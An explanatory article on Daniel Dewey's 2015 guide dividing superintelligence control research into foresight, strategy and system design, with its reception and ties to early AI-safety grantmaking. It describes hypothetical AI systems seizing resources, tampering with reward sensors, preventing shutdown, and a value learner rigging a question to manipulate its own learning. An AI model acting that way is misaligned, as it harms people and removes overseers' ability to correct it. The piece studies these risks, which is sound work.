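# Daniel Dewey's "Three areas of research on the superintelligence control problem" (2015)

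## What problem was the guide about, and why was it written?

*Three areas of research on the superintelligence control problem* is a short introduction to research on the risks of AI systems far more capable than people. Daniel Dewey wrote it to help students enter the field, and published it on 20 October 2015 through the Global Priorities Project, a small research group in Oxford. It divides the research into technical foresight (what superintelligent machines could be like), strategy (how society can best reduce the risk of losing control of them) and system design (how to build them reliably).

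Dewey studied computer science and philosophy at Carnegie Mellon University and worked as a software engineer at Google, according to a TEDxVienna speaker biography, before he moved to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study very large questions about the future of civilization. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history from the year FHI closed, dates the start of the institute's turn towards AI to 2011 and lists Dewey among its first technical AI safety researchers. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which grew out of discussions at FHI, became a bestseller in 2014. When Dewey wrote his guide, many people had therefore just heard of the problem, but few had worked on it.

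### The control problem

Dewey used "superintelligence" to mean an AI system that far exceeds human abilities in most domains. Bostrom's definition, which Fitch quotes in an interview with him in *Letter from Utopia*, is a little stricter because it requires greatly outperforming people in "virtually all domains of interest". A machine with a few lasting weaknesses could therefore meet Dewey's definition but not Bostrom's.

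The guide opens with Dewey's reasons for thinking superintelligent machines are possible. Conn (2015) reprinted this opening in *The Superintelligence Control Problem* for the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Dewey argues that the laws of physics and the theory of computational complexity (how much computation a problem requires) limit what any intelligent system can do. Human brains, and whole societies of them, are probably far below that limit, so continued work on AI and computing hardware should eventually produce systems more capable than we are. This is a reason to expect superintelligence at some point, but it gives no basis for estimating how quickly it will arrive.

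Dewey expected superintelligent systems to bring large benefits because they would be better than people at interpreting data, refining scientific theories, improving technologies and predicting complicated things such as the world economy, as far as these can be predicted. He thought the same competence would make them dangerous. A system given a task searches for plans that achieve it, and some of the best plans have side effects that people would object to. In particular, many tasks go better if the system controls physical resources that people would rather use for something else, and a superintelligent system could be very good at acquiring them. If such systems came to hold much more power than people do, people could end up with almost nothing. Unless the system had been designed to respect human values, its neglect of human needs could cause a global catastrophe or human extinction.

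The system in this argument does what it was built to do, but its plan takes no account of human needs. It does not have to hate people, be conscious or even malfunction. The weakest step is the move from skill to power. Dewey states it as a condition ("if these systems come to wield much more power than we do"), and the passage does not argue that the condition will hold. A reader who expects people to keep control of the factories, the money and the off switch can accept every other step and still think the outcome unlikely.

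He then called the problem of "understanding and managing these risks" the superintelligence control problem. This definition is broader than the usual one. Alfonseca and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, summarize Bostrom's control problem as a principal-agent problem, in which humans (the principal) must get a machine (the agent) to act in their interests, much as an employer must with an employee whose interests differ from the firm's. Bostrom's answers all act on the machine, either by limiting what it can do or by shaping its goals. Dewey's definition also includes working out whether the risk is real, and anything a government or a research community might do about it. The broader definition matters because two of the guide's three areas would fit badly within a pure engineering problem.

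### Convergent instrumental goals

Resources are especially important to the argument because they help with nearly any task. A system for designing drugs and a system for proving theorems have different final goals, but both do better with more computing power and energy, and worse if someone switches them off halfway. Researchers call acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown "convergent instrumental goals" because systems with very different final goals have reason to pursue them as means to those goals.

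Dewey's 2014 slides, *What could we do about intelligence explosion?*, describe how these goals could lead to a catastrophic accident. Someone accidentally misuses a system with extremely powerful inference and planning, for instance by giving it a badly chosen task. The system pursues self-improvement, resource acquisition and self-preservation as means to that task, and the side effects become global as its infrastructure spreads and it neutralizes threats.

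The slides add that over many uses such a catastrophe becomes likely. If each use has an independent chance *p* of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For illustration, if *p* is one in a thousand, the chance over a thousand uses is about 63%. The formula assumes that *p* stays constant, whereas people who learn from near misses would lower it. Still, the formula shows why someone might worry about a system that behaves well nearly every time.

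*Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which Karnofsky wrote for the American funder Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), gives a concrete example. DeepMind had trained a program to play Atari games by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, here the game score. A much more capable learner of the same type, not confined to a video game, could discover that the surest way to get a high reward is to alter the sensor that reports it, and then to prevent anyone from shutting the system down or undoing the change. This would formally solve the problem the designers set. Although avoiding shutdown was never part of the goal, a system good enough at planning would do so to achieve the goal.

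Dewey, too, considered it an open question how strongly to expect this in real machines. In his slides, he asks for better models of how convergent instrumental goals arise, whether designers could avoid or soften them, and whether their effects could at least be kept from spreading across the globe. The 2015 text is also more cautious than the slides, because its opening doesn't rely on the slides' starting premise of an intelligence explosion, meaning fast, repeated self-improvement up to superintelligence. A system that became superintelligent slowly, through ordinary research, would raise the same worry about resources.

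The most direct challenge came later, from inside FHI. According to Sandberg, Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that many uses of advanced AI have little need for a single agent with its own goals, and that an economy of separate AI services could deliver much of the benefit without some of the risks of agents. If Drexler is right, a large class of AI systems could be good at tasks without seeking resources. But somebody may still build agents, and choosing to build services instead would itself be a way of managing the risk, so Dewey's problem would remain, with a more hopeful answer.

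### What Dewey set aside

The guide briefly mentions two other dangers. Oppressive governments could use superintelligent systems for large-scale violence, and the transition to a superintelligent economy could be hard to navigate. Dewey thought both were worth studying, but he left them out because they seemed to him fairly separate from the control problem and "superficially" closer to the risks of AI in general, such as autonomous weapons and unemployment.

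Some months later, Karnofsky made nearly the same distinctions between accidents, misuse and wider economic change, but used them to set priorities. He kept misuse among his main concerns because he judged the possible damage nearly limitless. He gave economic disruption less weight because it would probably arrive gradually, do less extreme harm and attract more attention from others. Dewey's reason for the separation was subject matter, which suits a reading guide meant to cover one topic but is weaker as a claim about the world, because the problems can overlap. Karnofsky also warned that institutions racing to deploy powerful systems might skimp on precautions, in which case rivalry between states or companies, which looks like a misuse problem, becomes a cause of accidents.

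### How far away was it?

Dewey put the AI research of 2015 "at least a few decades" short of superintelligence. He called superintelligence "quite unlikely" to arrive within the next few decades, though he would have been surprised if it never came. He gave no probabilities. Karnofsky saw at least a 10% chance within 20 years of transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also thought it might quite plausibly take more than a century. The two views are compatible, since they concern different thresholds and Dewey wrote that merely human-like performance on many tasks would transform the economy.

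*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. AI agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their abilities are still too uneven to meet Dewey's definition, but only eleven years of his "few decades" have passed, and "quite unlikely" now looks too confident.

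With such a long timeline, anyone recruiting students in 2015 faced the awkward question of whether work done so early could be useful. Karnofsky had once put considerable weight on the argument that AI methods would change so much that early technical work would become irrelevant. He gave it less weight after concluding that transformative AI might come within 20 years and that there were open technical problems worth working on regardless. Dewey, who expected a longer wait, had already given a different answer in his 2014 slides. He thought planning a complete solution was probably too hard because people lacked the information, but they could help whoever faced the problem later to be better informed, coordinate better, and know more about technical safety.

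Dewey took climate science as his example. He concluded from its history that part-time academic work can be critical early in a field's life, that simplistic models stay useful for a long time, and that the whole process may take tens to hundreds of years. An introduction for students makes good sense on that view, because work that outlasts the people who begin it needs newcomers.

### Publication and response

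The Global Priorities Project was an unusual home for a student guide, since its intended audiences were policy makers and philanthropists, according to Grace's (2014) summary of its plans in *Conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project*. A few months before the guide appeared, Farquhar and Cotton-Barratt held a question-and-answer session, *We are Seb Farquhar and Owen Cotton-Barratt from the Global Priorities Project*. They described each of the organization's projects as an experiment and listed primers for policy makers among the formats they were trying. They had already produced a report on unprecedented technological risks, including AI.

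FHI was only indirectly involved in the guide's publication. Sandberg describes the Global Priorities Project as a collaboration between FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity that promotes the use of evidence to do as much good as possible. Grace noted that FHI employed some of the people who did the project's work, and until early 2015 the project used part of FHI's website. Dewey held a research fellowship based at FHI in January 2015, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Ensuring artificial intelligence benefits humanity* (2015). These connections do not make the guide an FHI publication, and there is no record that the institute commissioned or issued it.

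Dewey announced the guide in two posts and asked for comments on its content and format in both. In one, on the Effective Altruism Forum, he also summarized the three areas and offered to answer questions. That post has no comments. In the other, now hosted on LessWrong, a site where people have long discussed AI risk, he addressed people already doing research in the area. He was unsure whether it belonged there, but wanted their impressions because they had all found their own way into the field.

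Two organizations shared the guide. One was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that works on the theory of safe advanced AI, where Dewey was a research associate. In MIRI's November newsletter, Rob Bensinger gave the guide one line and listed it as coming from the Global Priorities Project. On 23 November the Future of Life Institute published the excerpt by Conn, who mentioned that MIRI's newsletter had highlighted the piece, so the newsletter probably prompted the excerpt. The excerpt stops before the three areas and refers readers to the full article.

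*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) is the only paper known to cite the guide. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, collected almost forty published definitions of the control problem and related terms to distil his own. His sources include a Reddit comment and a Wikipedia article. He quotes Dewey's account of the risk at length but does not discuss it. Yampolskiy defines the problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control" while benefiting from a superior intelligence, and he argues that this is impossible. Dewey's definition is less demanding, since people can manage a risk without eliminating it.

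This is a small response, even for a short web article. The project's readership was modest. Farquhar and Cotton-Barratt reported that their most popular post had drawn around 1,000 page views in a year, although traffic was rising quickly on their new site. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute released another text that Dewey helped to write that year, the research agenda that became Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, alongside an open letter whose signatories included Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Musk announced a $10 million grant programme at the same time. Citations are a poor test of a text for beginners, who seldom cite whatever first brought them to a subject. But the surviving traces are of the guide's title and its statement of the problem, and the division into three areas hardly appears outside Dewey's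 own announcement.

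## What are the three areas, and how do they depend on each other?

In his summary announcing the guide, Dewey says he sorts research by the question it ultimately tries to answer and by how the answer would help reduce risk. Academic fields more often divide by method or subject. A proof about reward-seeking agents would therefore count as technical foresight if it shows how such agents would behave, and as system design if it shows how to build better ones. Dewey had found the division helpful for planning and for seeing where particular ideas fit, but he offered it as provisional, writing that there were three usefully distinct areas "for the moment".

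| Area | Question | How the answer helps | What it gives the other areas | Whom it could attract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical foresight | What properties could superintelligent machines have? | People understand the risks and can explain them, which can win support for research and for carrying out strategies | Requirements and options for strategy and system design | People who demand rigour, especially if the work follows good methods and standards |
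| Strategy | How can society best reduce the risk of losing control of such machines? | Society learns which responses are worth pursuing, which was still unclear in 2015 | A clearer view of which questions matter most | People and funders who currently see no effective way to reduce the risk |
| System design | How can engineers build machines with the technical properties that a strategy requires? | Strategies that depend on those properties become possible | Evidence about which policies are feasible | People and funders, and by 2015 it had already attracted both |

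Strategy research concerns how governments, companies and scientists should respond to a dangerous technology, a question for people who study politics, economics or law at least as much as for computer scientists. The guide's three areas therefore cover the whole field, including its non-technical part.

None of the three areas reduces risk by itself. Knowing that a machine would seize resources does not stop it, and a strategy needs someone to carry it out. Dewey writes that the direct effect of system design is to enable strategies, so a method for building reliable machines achieves little if the relevant developers never use it. How to get them to use it is a strategic question. Strategy is therefore central to the scheme, although Dewey does not rank the areas.

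The dependence between the areas is also circular. Strategists need to know what the machines could do and what engineers could build, while engineers need to know which properties a strategy requires. If each group waited for finished answers from the others, nobody could start. They can instead begin with rough answers and revise them, an incremental approach Dewey had already argued for.

Dewey thinks system design research, which aims at practical knowledge of how to build safe machines, could be especially valuable if superintelligence arrives surprisingly early. He does not give a reason, but a plausible one is that developers can apply a tested technique at once, whereas a treaty or a new research community takes years to establish.

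### The three questions of 2014

In slides from May 2014, Dewey began his discussion of what to do by listing complete solutions that people might one day adopt. These included safety engineering that reduces the risk of catastrophic misuse to an acceptable level, and regulation of some kinds of AI research or use. The radical options included extensive surveillance and a controlled intelligence explosion guided by humane values. He judged these solutions too hard to plan in full, so he asked instead how well informed, well coordinated and technically prepared the people who eventually face the problem will be.

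These questions closely match the three areas. Technical foresight would better inform future people, strategy would help them coordinate, and system design would give them technical knowledge. This match is an inference, because Dewey does not mention the slides in his summary of the guide. It is also weaker for strategy than for the other two areas, since a society might choose a strategy that needs little coordination, such as backing one careful project.

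Policy had a smaller place in the slides, where Dewey thought science could answer most of the three questions, with a "dash" of policy on managing technological risk. He listed research questions under five headings: intelligence explosion, inference and planning, convergent instrumental goals, global side effects, and control. Under planning, he asked how good planning could get with given resources and which resources were bottlenecks. Under side effects, he asked which pathways to harm were the most promising and how thoroughly people could block them. Under control, he asked how reliably people could predict or prevent an explosion in its early stages, and whether they could encode humane values in a machine.

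Under the guide's principle, the first four headings belong mostly to technical foresight, and much of the fifth belongs to system design. None of them is about how people might cooperate, but by October 2015 strategy had become a separate area.

### Foresight: the reward engineering principle

In his summary, Dewey names no papers under any of the areas. Three of his own works fit the areas well, although he may not have sorted the works this way.

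*Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle* (Dewey, 2014) is the closest fit for technical foresight. Dewey argues that as reinforcement learning systems become more general and more autonomous, designing rewards that produce the behaviour people want becomes both more important and more difficult. Early researchers could mostly ignore the choice of reward and work on achieving arbitrary goals efficiently. A program that can only move pieces on a board has few ways to earn its reward other than playing well, but a system that can write software, send messages and spend money has many more, including some that its designers never considered. If it works alone for long periods, nobody is there to notice. The paper counts as foresight because it describes how a property of machines changes as they improve, though it does not propose a solution.

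Engineers now face this problem routinely. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) surveys reinforcement learning for tasks such as writing, repairing and testing code, and treats the reward as a design problem in its own right. It lists proxy misalignment as a common failure. This happens when the rewarded measure diverges from what people wanted from the code. Software ought to be a favourable case, since a computer can run the code and check the result. The survey therefore supports Dewey's claim that reward design is important. It is weaker evidence that the difficulty grows with ability, because showing that would require comparing weaker and stronger systems on similar tasks.

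How reward design bears on the control problem remains open. *Reward Function Design*, an essay for alignment researchers, starts from the question of which reward functions, if any, would produce agents that do not ruthlessly seek power. Its main reason for hope is that human social instincts seem to show that such reward functions exist. If so, the problem Dewey's principle describes is hard but may be solvable.

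Richard Loosemore disputed this way of reasoning about future machines in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, which appeared alongside Dewey's paper in the proceedings of the AAAI spring symposium *Implementing Selves with Safe Motivational Systems and Self-Improvement*. He argued that many disaster stories assume an incoherent machine, one clever enough to outwit everyone but committed to a reading of its goal that it can see is absurd. The usual answer is that a reward can produce a machine that knows what people meant but doesn't have the goal of doing it.

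A more general doubt is whether anyone can do rigorous research on machines that do not exist. In his introduction to *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection he edited that includes work by Dewey, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2016) warns that the current state of AI tells us too little to narrow down what superintelligence might be like, and that most proposals simply assume an agent with goals, rather like us. He feared that such work could come to look more like theology than science.

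Conditional claims are the best defence against this objection. The reward engineering principle concerns systems trained by reinforcement learning, and it can be true of them whether or not the first superintelligent machine is one. But somebody still has to judge how likely the condition is to hold. Foresight can also lower the estimate of risk. For example, Bishop, another contributor to Müller's volume, argues that machines will never reach superintelligence because they will lack consciousness and understanding. If that were right, strategists and engineers would have much less to do.

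### Strategy: ending the period of risk

Dewey's main strategic work, a chapter in the same volume, is about a fast takeoff, in which an AI system becomes superintelligent so quickly that people have little time to react. FHI announced the chapter on 16 December 2015, about two months after the guide appeared.

Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, starts from the possibility that at some point every AI development project will carry some risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe for humanity. Our chances of survival would then decay exponentially until something ended the period of risk. The calculation is the same as in his slides, with projects in place of uses. If each project carried an independent risk of 2%, the chance of surviving *n* projects would be 0.98^*n*, which is about 50% after 34 projects and 13% after 100. Halving the risk to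 1% would move the 50% mark to 69 projects, but the chance would still fall towards zero. On these assumptions, making each project somewhat safer would only delay the catastrophe, which is why the chapter is about ending the risk.

Like the slides, this assumes a constant risk. If each project instead carried half the risk of the one before, again starting from 2%, humanity would have about a 96% chance of surviving an endless series of them. Ordinary progress in safety would then end the period of risk without any grand strategy. But this may not happen by itself. Dewey notes that many projects may be unable or unwilling to invest enough to solve the control problem robustly, so a careless later project could be as dangerous as an early one.

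A good strategy must allow for such projects, and Dewey sets two further conditions. It has to survive government involvement, whether governments take projects over, regulate them or restrict them. It also has to allow for the extra difficulty of solving some form of the control problem, beyond the difficulty of building AI at all. He finds four classes of strategy that could plausibly end the risk period:

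- **International coordination:** governments agree to prevent dangerous projects.
- **Sovereign AI:** an AI system acts on its own authority to prevent them.
- **An AI-empowered project:** a group of people uses powerful AI under its own control to do the same.
- **Another decisive technological advantage:** somebody gains the necessary power from a different technology.

The choice among these approaches determines what is needed from the other two areas. A sovereign AI would require the most from system design, because people would have to trust its values without supervision, perhaps permanently. International coordination could work with much less advanced machines, but governments would need foresight to be convinced of the danger and to recognize risky projects. An AI-empowered project falls between the two, with the added worry of what the people in charge would do with their power.

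### System design: learning what to value

Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) is the earliest of the three works and the one most clearly about building something. It begins with foresight, arguing that an agent trained by reinforcement learning aims to maximize its expected reward, which is not a human goal, so very capable agents of this kind would often work against us. The paper then proposes a different design, the value learner, which infers what people want from evidence instead of being given a fixed objective. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) compares this with how children learn values as they grow up. LessWrong's reference page *Value learning* credits Dewey with the suggestion, though several people had proposed ways to give machines human values between about 2004 and 2010.

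The design uses utility functions, which assign a number to each possible outcome according to how good it is. An ordinary agent has one. A value learner has many candidates and a probability for each. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains the decision rule, the agent considers every possible future interaction history *h*, meaning the whole sequence of its actions and observations from the beginning. It scores each action *a* as follows and takes the one with the highest score:

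score of *a* = Σ over *h* of P(*h* | *a*) × [Σ over *U* of P(*U* | *h*) × *U*(*h*)]

The first probability is the chance that the future *h* happens if the agent takes action *a*, given the history so far. Inside the brackets, the agent rates that future by every candidate utility function *U* and weights each rating by how probable *U* would be given the evidence in *h*.

In an invented example of the rule, a system is screening possible drugs and could finish sooner by taking over some servers at a nearby hospital. It assigns 80% probability to a utility function on which people care only about speed, and 20% to one on which they also need the servers for patients. The system can take the servers, use only its own machines, or ask the hospital and act on an honest answer. Asking subtracts one point of utility because of the delay.

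| Action | Value if only speed matters (80%) | Value if patients need the servers (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the servers | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Use its own machines | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ask, then act on the answer | 9 | 5 | 8.2 |

A system with speed as its fixed objective would take the servers, for a value of 10. The value learner asks first, although nobody programmed it to. Asking has a higher expected value because the system can use the answer to update its probabilities before it acts. But the good behaviour depends on the numbers. If the system couldn't ask and became more than about 87% confident that only speed mattered, it would take the servers and accept the risk to patients.

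The example also shows how the rule can go wrong. Suppose the system can word its question so that the hospital always says yes, and its designers have told it to treat any yes as proof that only speed matters. Every future in which it asks this loaded question then scores 9, which beats 8.2, so the system asks it and takes the servers. This happens because the rule rates each future by the probabilities that would hold in it, and the system can influence those probabilities.

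Armstrong worked out when agents have a reason to manipulate their own learning like this, and gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem completely. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* later identified the property that rules out manipulation. A learning process is "uninfluenceable" if the function being learned depends only on the environment and is outside the agent's control. Learning then resembles ordinary Bayesian updating, in which an observation counts as evidence only to the extent that it depends on what is true. In the example, a system that knows the hospital would say yes in either case learns nothing from a yes. Its confidence stays at 80%, so its best option after the loaded question is to use its own machines, which has a value of 5, and asking the honest question is again the better choice.

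This repair leaves three problems. First, Dewey's value learners work only if their designers can tell them what counts as evidence about the right utility function. It may be easier to specify that an informed, honest answer from the hospital is evidence than to write down everything the hospital cares about, but people have biases and can be fooled, so their answers are imperfect evidence even when nobody is manipulating them. Second, the right utility function has to be among the candidates, since no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. The third problem is practical. The *Value learning* page compares Dewey's agent with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner with unlimited computing power, and no real computer could examine every possible future. The 2011 paper specifies what to aim for, but engineers would still have to find something they could build that comes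 close to it.

### One risk in all three areas

A system that takes over resources to do its task raises questions in all three areas, and the answers in one area change the work in the others. Müller quotes an example from Steve Omohundro, another contributor to his volume, in which the harmless goal of winning at chess gives a machine reasons for "breaking into computers and robbing banks". A foresight researcher would ask which chess programs would behave this way. A program that only searches through board positions would not plan to rob a bank, but a system that can act in the outside world and work out that more hardware would win it more games might. Suppose foresight research also answered Dewey's question about bottlenecks by finding that computing power helps such systems far more than money or energy does.

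Strategists could use that result. Governments might monitor large purchases of computing power, which would help little if something else were the bottleneck. They might also let developers run very capable systems only on a fixed allotment of hardware.

Engineers would then have a definite property to aim for. They could penalize the system for using extra hardware, but it might avoid the penalty by persuading people to run programs for it. They could build a value learner that asks before it expands, provided it couldn't rig the answers. Dewey also names containment as a capability that a strategy might require. If the engineers found that they could guarantee the limit for weaker systems but not for the strongest, the strategists would have to change the rule, perhaps by holding back the strongest systems. Foresight researchers would need to find the level of ability at which the guarantee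 fails.

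## Did the division shape early grantmaking?

No known record connects the guide to any grant, and the field's first grant programme chose its projects before the guide appeared. Dewey's career is the main reason to suspect an influence, because he helped run that programme and then became Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk. FHI, where he had worked, appears in records from this period as a recipient of grants, not a funder.

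| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2015 | Elon Musk pledges $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which soon calls for proposals |
| 1 July 2015 | The institute announces 37 grants |
| By 17 September 2015 | Open Philanthropy has published its first investigation of AI risk and hired a contractor to look further |
| 20 October 2015 | Dewey's guide appears |
| By 29 April 2016 | Dewey is a program officer at Open Philanthropy |
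| May 2016 | Karnofsky publishes the case for making AI risk a priority |
| 2017 | Dewey gives a talk on the funder's strategy and publishes an assessment of MIRI's work |
| 2021 and 2022 | Open Philanthropy funds Dewey's own writing |

### The grants that came before the guide

The Future of Life Institute had $6 million of Musk's money to spend in its first round, and nearly 300 teams applied. Open Philanthropy concluded that $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded, so it added $1,186,000. In July the institute announced in *$11M AI safety research program launched* that it planned to award about $7 million. It later reported in *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* that the round gave $6.5 million to 37 researchers.

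The largest grant was for strategy. The institute recommended $1.5 million, about a fifth of the planned total, for a research centre with Bostrom as principal investigator. In their proposal, *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the applicants promised policies that governments and industry leaders could enact. They explicitly focused on the long term and on AI systems that exceed human abilities in most domains. They argued that safety strategies might take decades to carry out, so the work had to start well before anyone could build such systems. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) puts the grant at £1 million and says it was for both policy and technical research. Oxford shared the centre with Cambridge, and Bostrom led it with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, according to *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*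 (2015), an announcement from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Strategy, in nearly Dewey's sense, therefore had a funder more than three months before he published the guide.

The institute sorted the topics in its call mostly by discipline, into computer science, law and ethics, economics, and education and outreach, rather than by anything like Dewey's three areas. It also invited separate proposals for policy centres. In hindsight, many of the winning projects fit the three areas. Seth Baum planned to map the steps by which people might build superintelligence and estimate how likely each step was, which is technical foresight. Thomas Dietterich's project on systems that act cautiously in situations their designers never anticipated is system design. Owen Cotton-Barratt, of the organization that later published the guide, won a grant to model whether safety researchers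 should work on near-term or distant problems, which is close to strategy. But the institute also funded work on trading algorithms that could destabilize financial markets, on tax policy in an automated economy, and on autonomous weapons, while Dewey's guide excludes weapons and unemployment from the control problem.

Any influence in 2015 may have run from the grants to the guide. Dewey had spent months helping to administer a competition with hundreds of entries, and could have learned from them what kinds of research people propose. When he announced the guide, he remarked that system design had already attracted researchers and funders, which fits that experience, but he never said where the division came from.

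### Open Philanthropy before and after Dewey

Open Philanthropy's interest in the subject also predates the guide. In its first investigation, Open Philanthropy considered funding technical research, research in law, ethics, economics and policy, and education. The investigation left open questions, including how soon advanced AI might arrive and what specific risks it might pose, which technical research would most reduce those risks, and what policy research or advocacy could do about misuse. These questions are close to the guide's three areas of foresight, system design and strategy, but Open Philanthropy had published them by mid-September. Anyone thinking carefully about the problem in 2015 might have arrived at similar questions, so a resemblance between the guide and later grants is weak evidence of influence.

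Nobody has published the exact date of Dewey's appointment. In *Open Philanthropy Project Update*, Karnofsky (2015) wrote on 17 September that the field was changing fast enough to need a full-time specialist, and that the funder had begun working with an unnamed contractor who might become a program officer. The following April, in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, he wrote that the funder had begun working with Dewey "on a trial basis" and now counted him among its program officers. These dates suggest that the contractor was almost certainly Dewey. If so, he was already surveying the field for a funder when he published his survey of it for students, and the two jobs may well have drawn on the same thinking. This inferred overlap is the closest link between the guide and a grantmaker.

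When Karnofsky made the public case for the area in May 2016, he mentioned Dewey for his connections, namely his earlier posts at FHI, the Future of Life Institute and MIRI, and the researchers he had met through the 2015 call. He did not mention the guide. He argued that the problem was important, that other funders neglected it and that useful work was possible, and he planned four main kinds of grant:

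- support for organizations and researchers already working on the risks
- technical research to prevent accidents
- independent analysis of strategy and policy
- fellowships and similar programmes to train people who understand both AI and its risks

He was warier of the strategic work than of the technical work. He thought that people paid by a foundation to talk about misuse have an incentive to attract attention to it, and that this attention could bring regulation before anyone knew what to regulate. He still wanted some of this analysis, partly because badly judged regulation was already a danger and a credible institution might argue against it. He had fewer worries about the technical work, and he had found more goodwill than he expected. Of 35 AI researchers the funder asked for a conversation, 25 had agreed by then, and few of them were strong sceptics. But several prominent researchers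 who might have been sceptical declined to talk.

### Two kinds of risk in 2017

In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk about Open Philanthropy's plans, Dewey (2017) divides the risks into strategic risks and misalignment risks. Strategic risks come from how governments, companies and other powerful actors react to the prospect of transformative AI. These actors might race each other, start a conflict to stop a rival from getting ahead, or use a lead to take resources and rights from everyone else. Misalignment risks arise if people come to exert most of their influence on the world through AI systems but cannot make those systems reliably pursue what their operators intend.

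The talk divides dangers by their cause, whereas the 2015 guide divides research by the question it answers, so the talk's two categories are not just the guide's three areas with technical foresight removed. The talk's strategic risks include deliberate misuse, which the guide excludes. Strategy in the guide's sense is also needed against both dangers, since governments would have to decide what to do about misaligned systems too. The simpler explanation for the two categories is that Dewey was using his employer's terms. On its page about the focus area, Open Philanthropy likewise distinguished technical research to prevent accidents from strategic and policy work to prepare society.

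Both technical priorities in the talk belong to system design. The first, reward learning, resembles the value learning Dewey proposed in 2011. The system would learn its task by interacting with people, and act conservatively when it is unsure and the stakes are high. The second, reliability, concerns how a system behaves after training. Engineers can train it on only a small part of the situations it will meet, and they need to know that it will not behave very differently in the rest. He illustrated the problem with a picture of a panda altered to make an image classifier mislabel it.

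The talk still covered questions of technical foresight, but no longer as a separate area of research. Dewey treated the size and possible timing of AI's impact as a premise for the whole programme, and left it to strategists to work out how different scenarios would unfold. For a funder, the most important foresight question was how hard alignment would be, and he reported that opinions varied widely. Some researchers expected to solve the problems in the ordinary course of making AI useful, while others saw many open problems that they had no idea how to approach. Dewey chose to build the alignment field anyway, because little would be lost if the problems turned out to be easy. By that reasoning, the funder could spend the money without first knowing the answer, which may be why foresight was not treated separately.

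### Paying for a field

Open Philanthropy planned to address both kinds of risk through field building, which meant funding people, positions and meetings to grow a research community rather than paying for particular results. One of Dewey's arguments for this was that a funder can at least track whether a field is growing and which grants helped, but can't rerun history to see which intervention saves the future. He admitted that growth might be the wrong goal.

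On the technical side, university departments already had people with the right skills, so the plan was to support professors, who would take on students, who would meet at workshops. The biggest grant went to Stuart Russell and his colleagues at the new Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* gives the amount as $5.5 million, nearly as much as the Future of Life Institute's entire first round. Dewey also described a large grant to Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues in Montreal, without giving the amount, and smaller planning grants that allowed time to talk with other professors. He hoped to offer a fellowship for PhD students that autumn, and expected many of the best ideas to come from them. The 2015 investigation had already covered whether a philanthropist could help in this way.

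Strategy was much harder. "We're not really sure how to build this field," Dewey told his audience. The work required people who understood geopolitics, technology policy and machine learning, and no academic discipline trained them. The funder supported FHI and made a few experimental grants to see who would be productive. When asked how this would help prevent an arms race, Dewey said that nobody should be inventing a strategy in a panic at the last minute, and that since people did not yet know what to do, it made sense to train full-time experts who could find out.

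According to Open Philanthropy's review of the 2015 grants, *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Dewey thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and nine others looked good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. It probably would not have funded any of the six projects on policy and strategy, although it had looked at them only briefly. The grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organized or taken part in 87 workshops. That was a respectable start for projects whose budgets averaged about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost. But its staff had also become more worried about researchers who put a safety label on work they would have done anyway, which a count of papers would include as growth.

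Technical research clearly got more money and confidence than strategy research. This doesn't settle whether Dewey's three areas influenced anyone, because his guide has no rule for dividing a budget among them. The shortage of strategists and the fear of premature regulation are enough to explain the pattern.

### Funding for an early arrival

Dewey put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10%. He gave a fixed year because Open Philanthropy had spoken of "20 years" in 2016, and he didn't want to keep repeating "20 years" as time passed. He said a major test for grants was whether the work would be useful if artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly anything a person can) arrived within about 20 years. This threshold was slightly different from the one in his estimate.

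A funder can apply this test even if it thinks advanced AI is unlikely to arrive early. Early money matters less if advanced AI takes a century, because many other people will have time to work on safety. If it takes 15 years, the few people a funder supported at the start may be most of the experts available. The test seems to conflict with slow field building, and in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* the funder's staff called AI risk a "very long-time-horizon cause" in which they could not yet point to tangible impact. Dewey thought the two were compatible, because PhD students who already had most of the skills were among the quickest sources of new experts.

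The estimate is easy to confuse with a figure from a survey by Müller and Bostrom, which Open Philanthropy cited in its 2015 investigation. Many AI researchers in that survey gave a 10% chance that, within 10 years, machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The researchers were judging when AI would reach a level of ability, while the later estimate was Open Philanthropy's own and concerned the size of AI's effect on the world. The change from 10 years to 20 therefore does not mean that anyone had become less worried.

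### Dewey's assessment of MIRI

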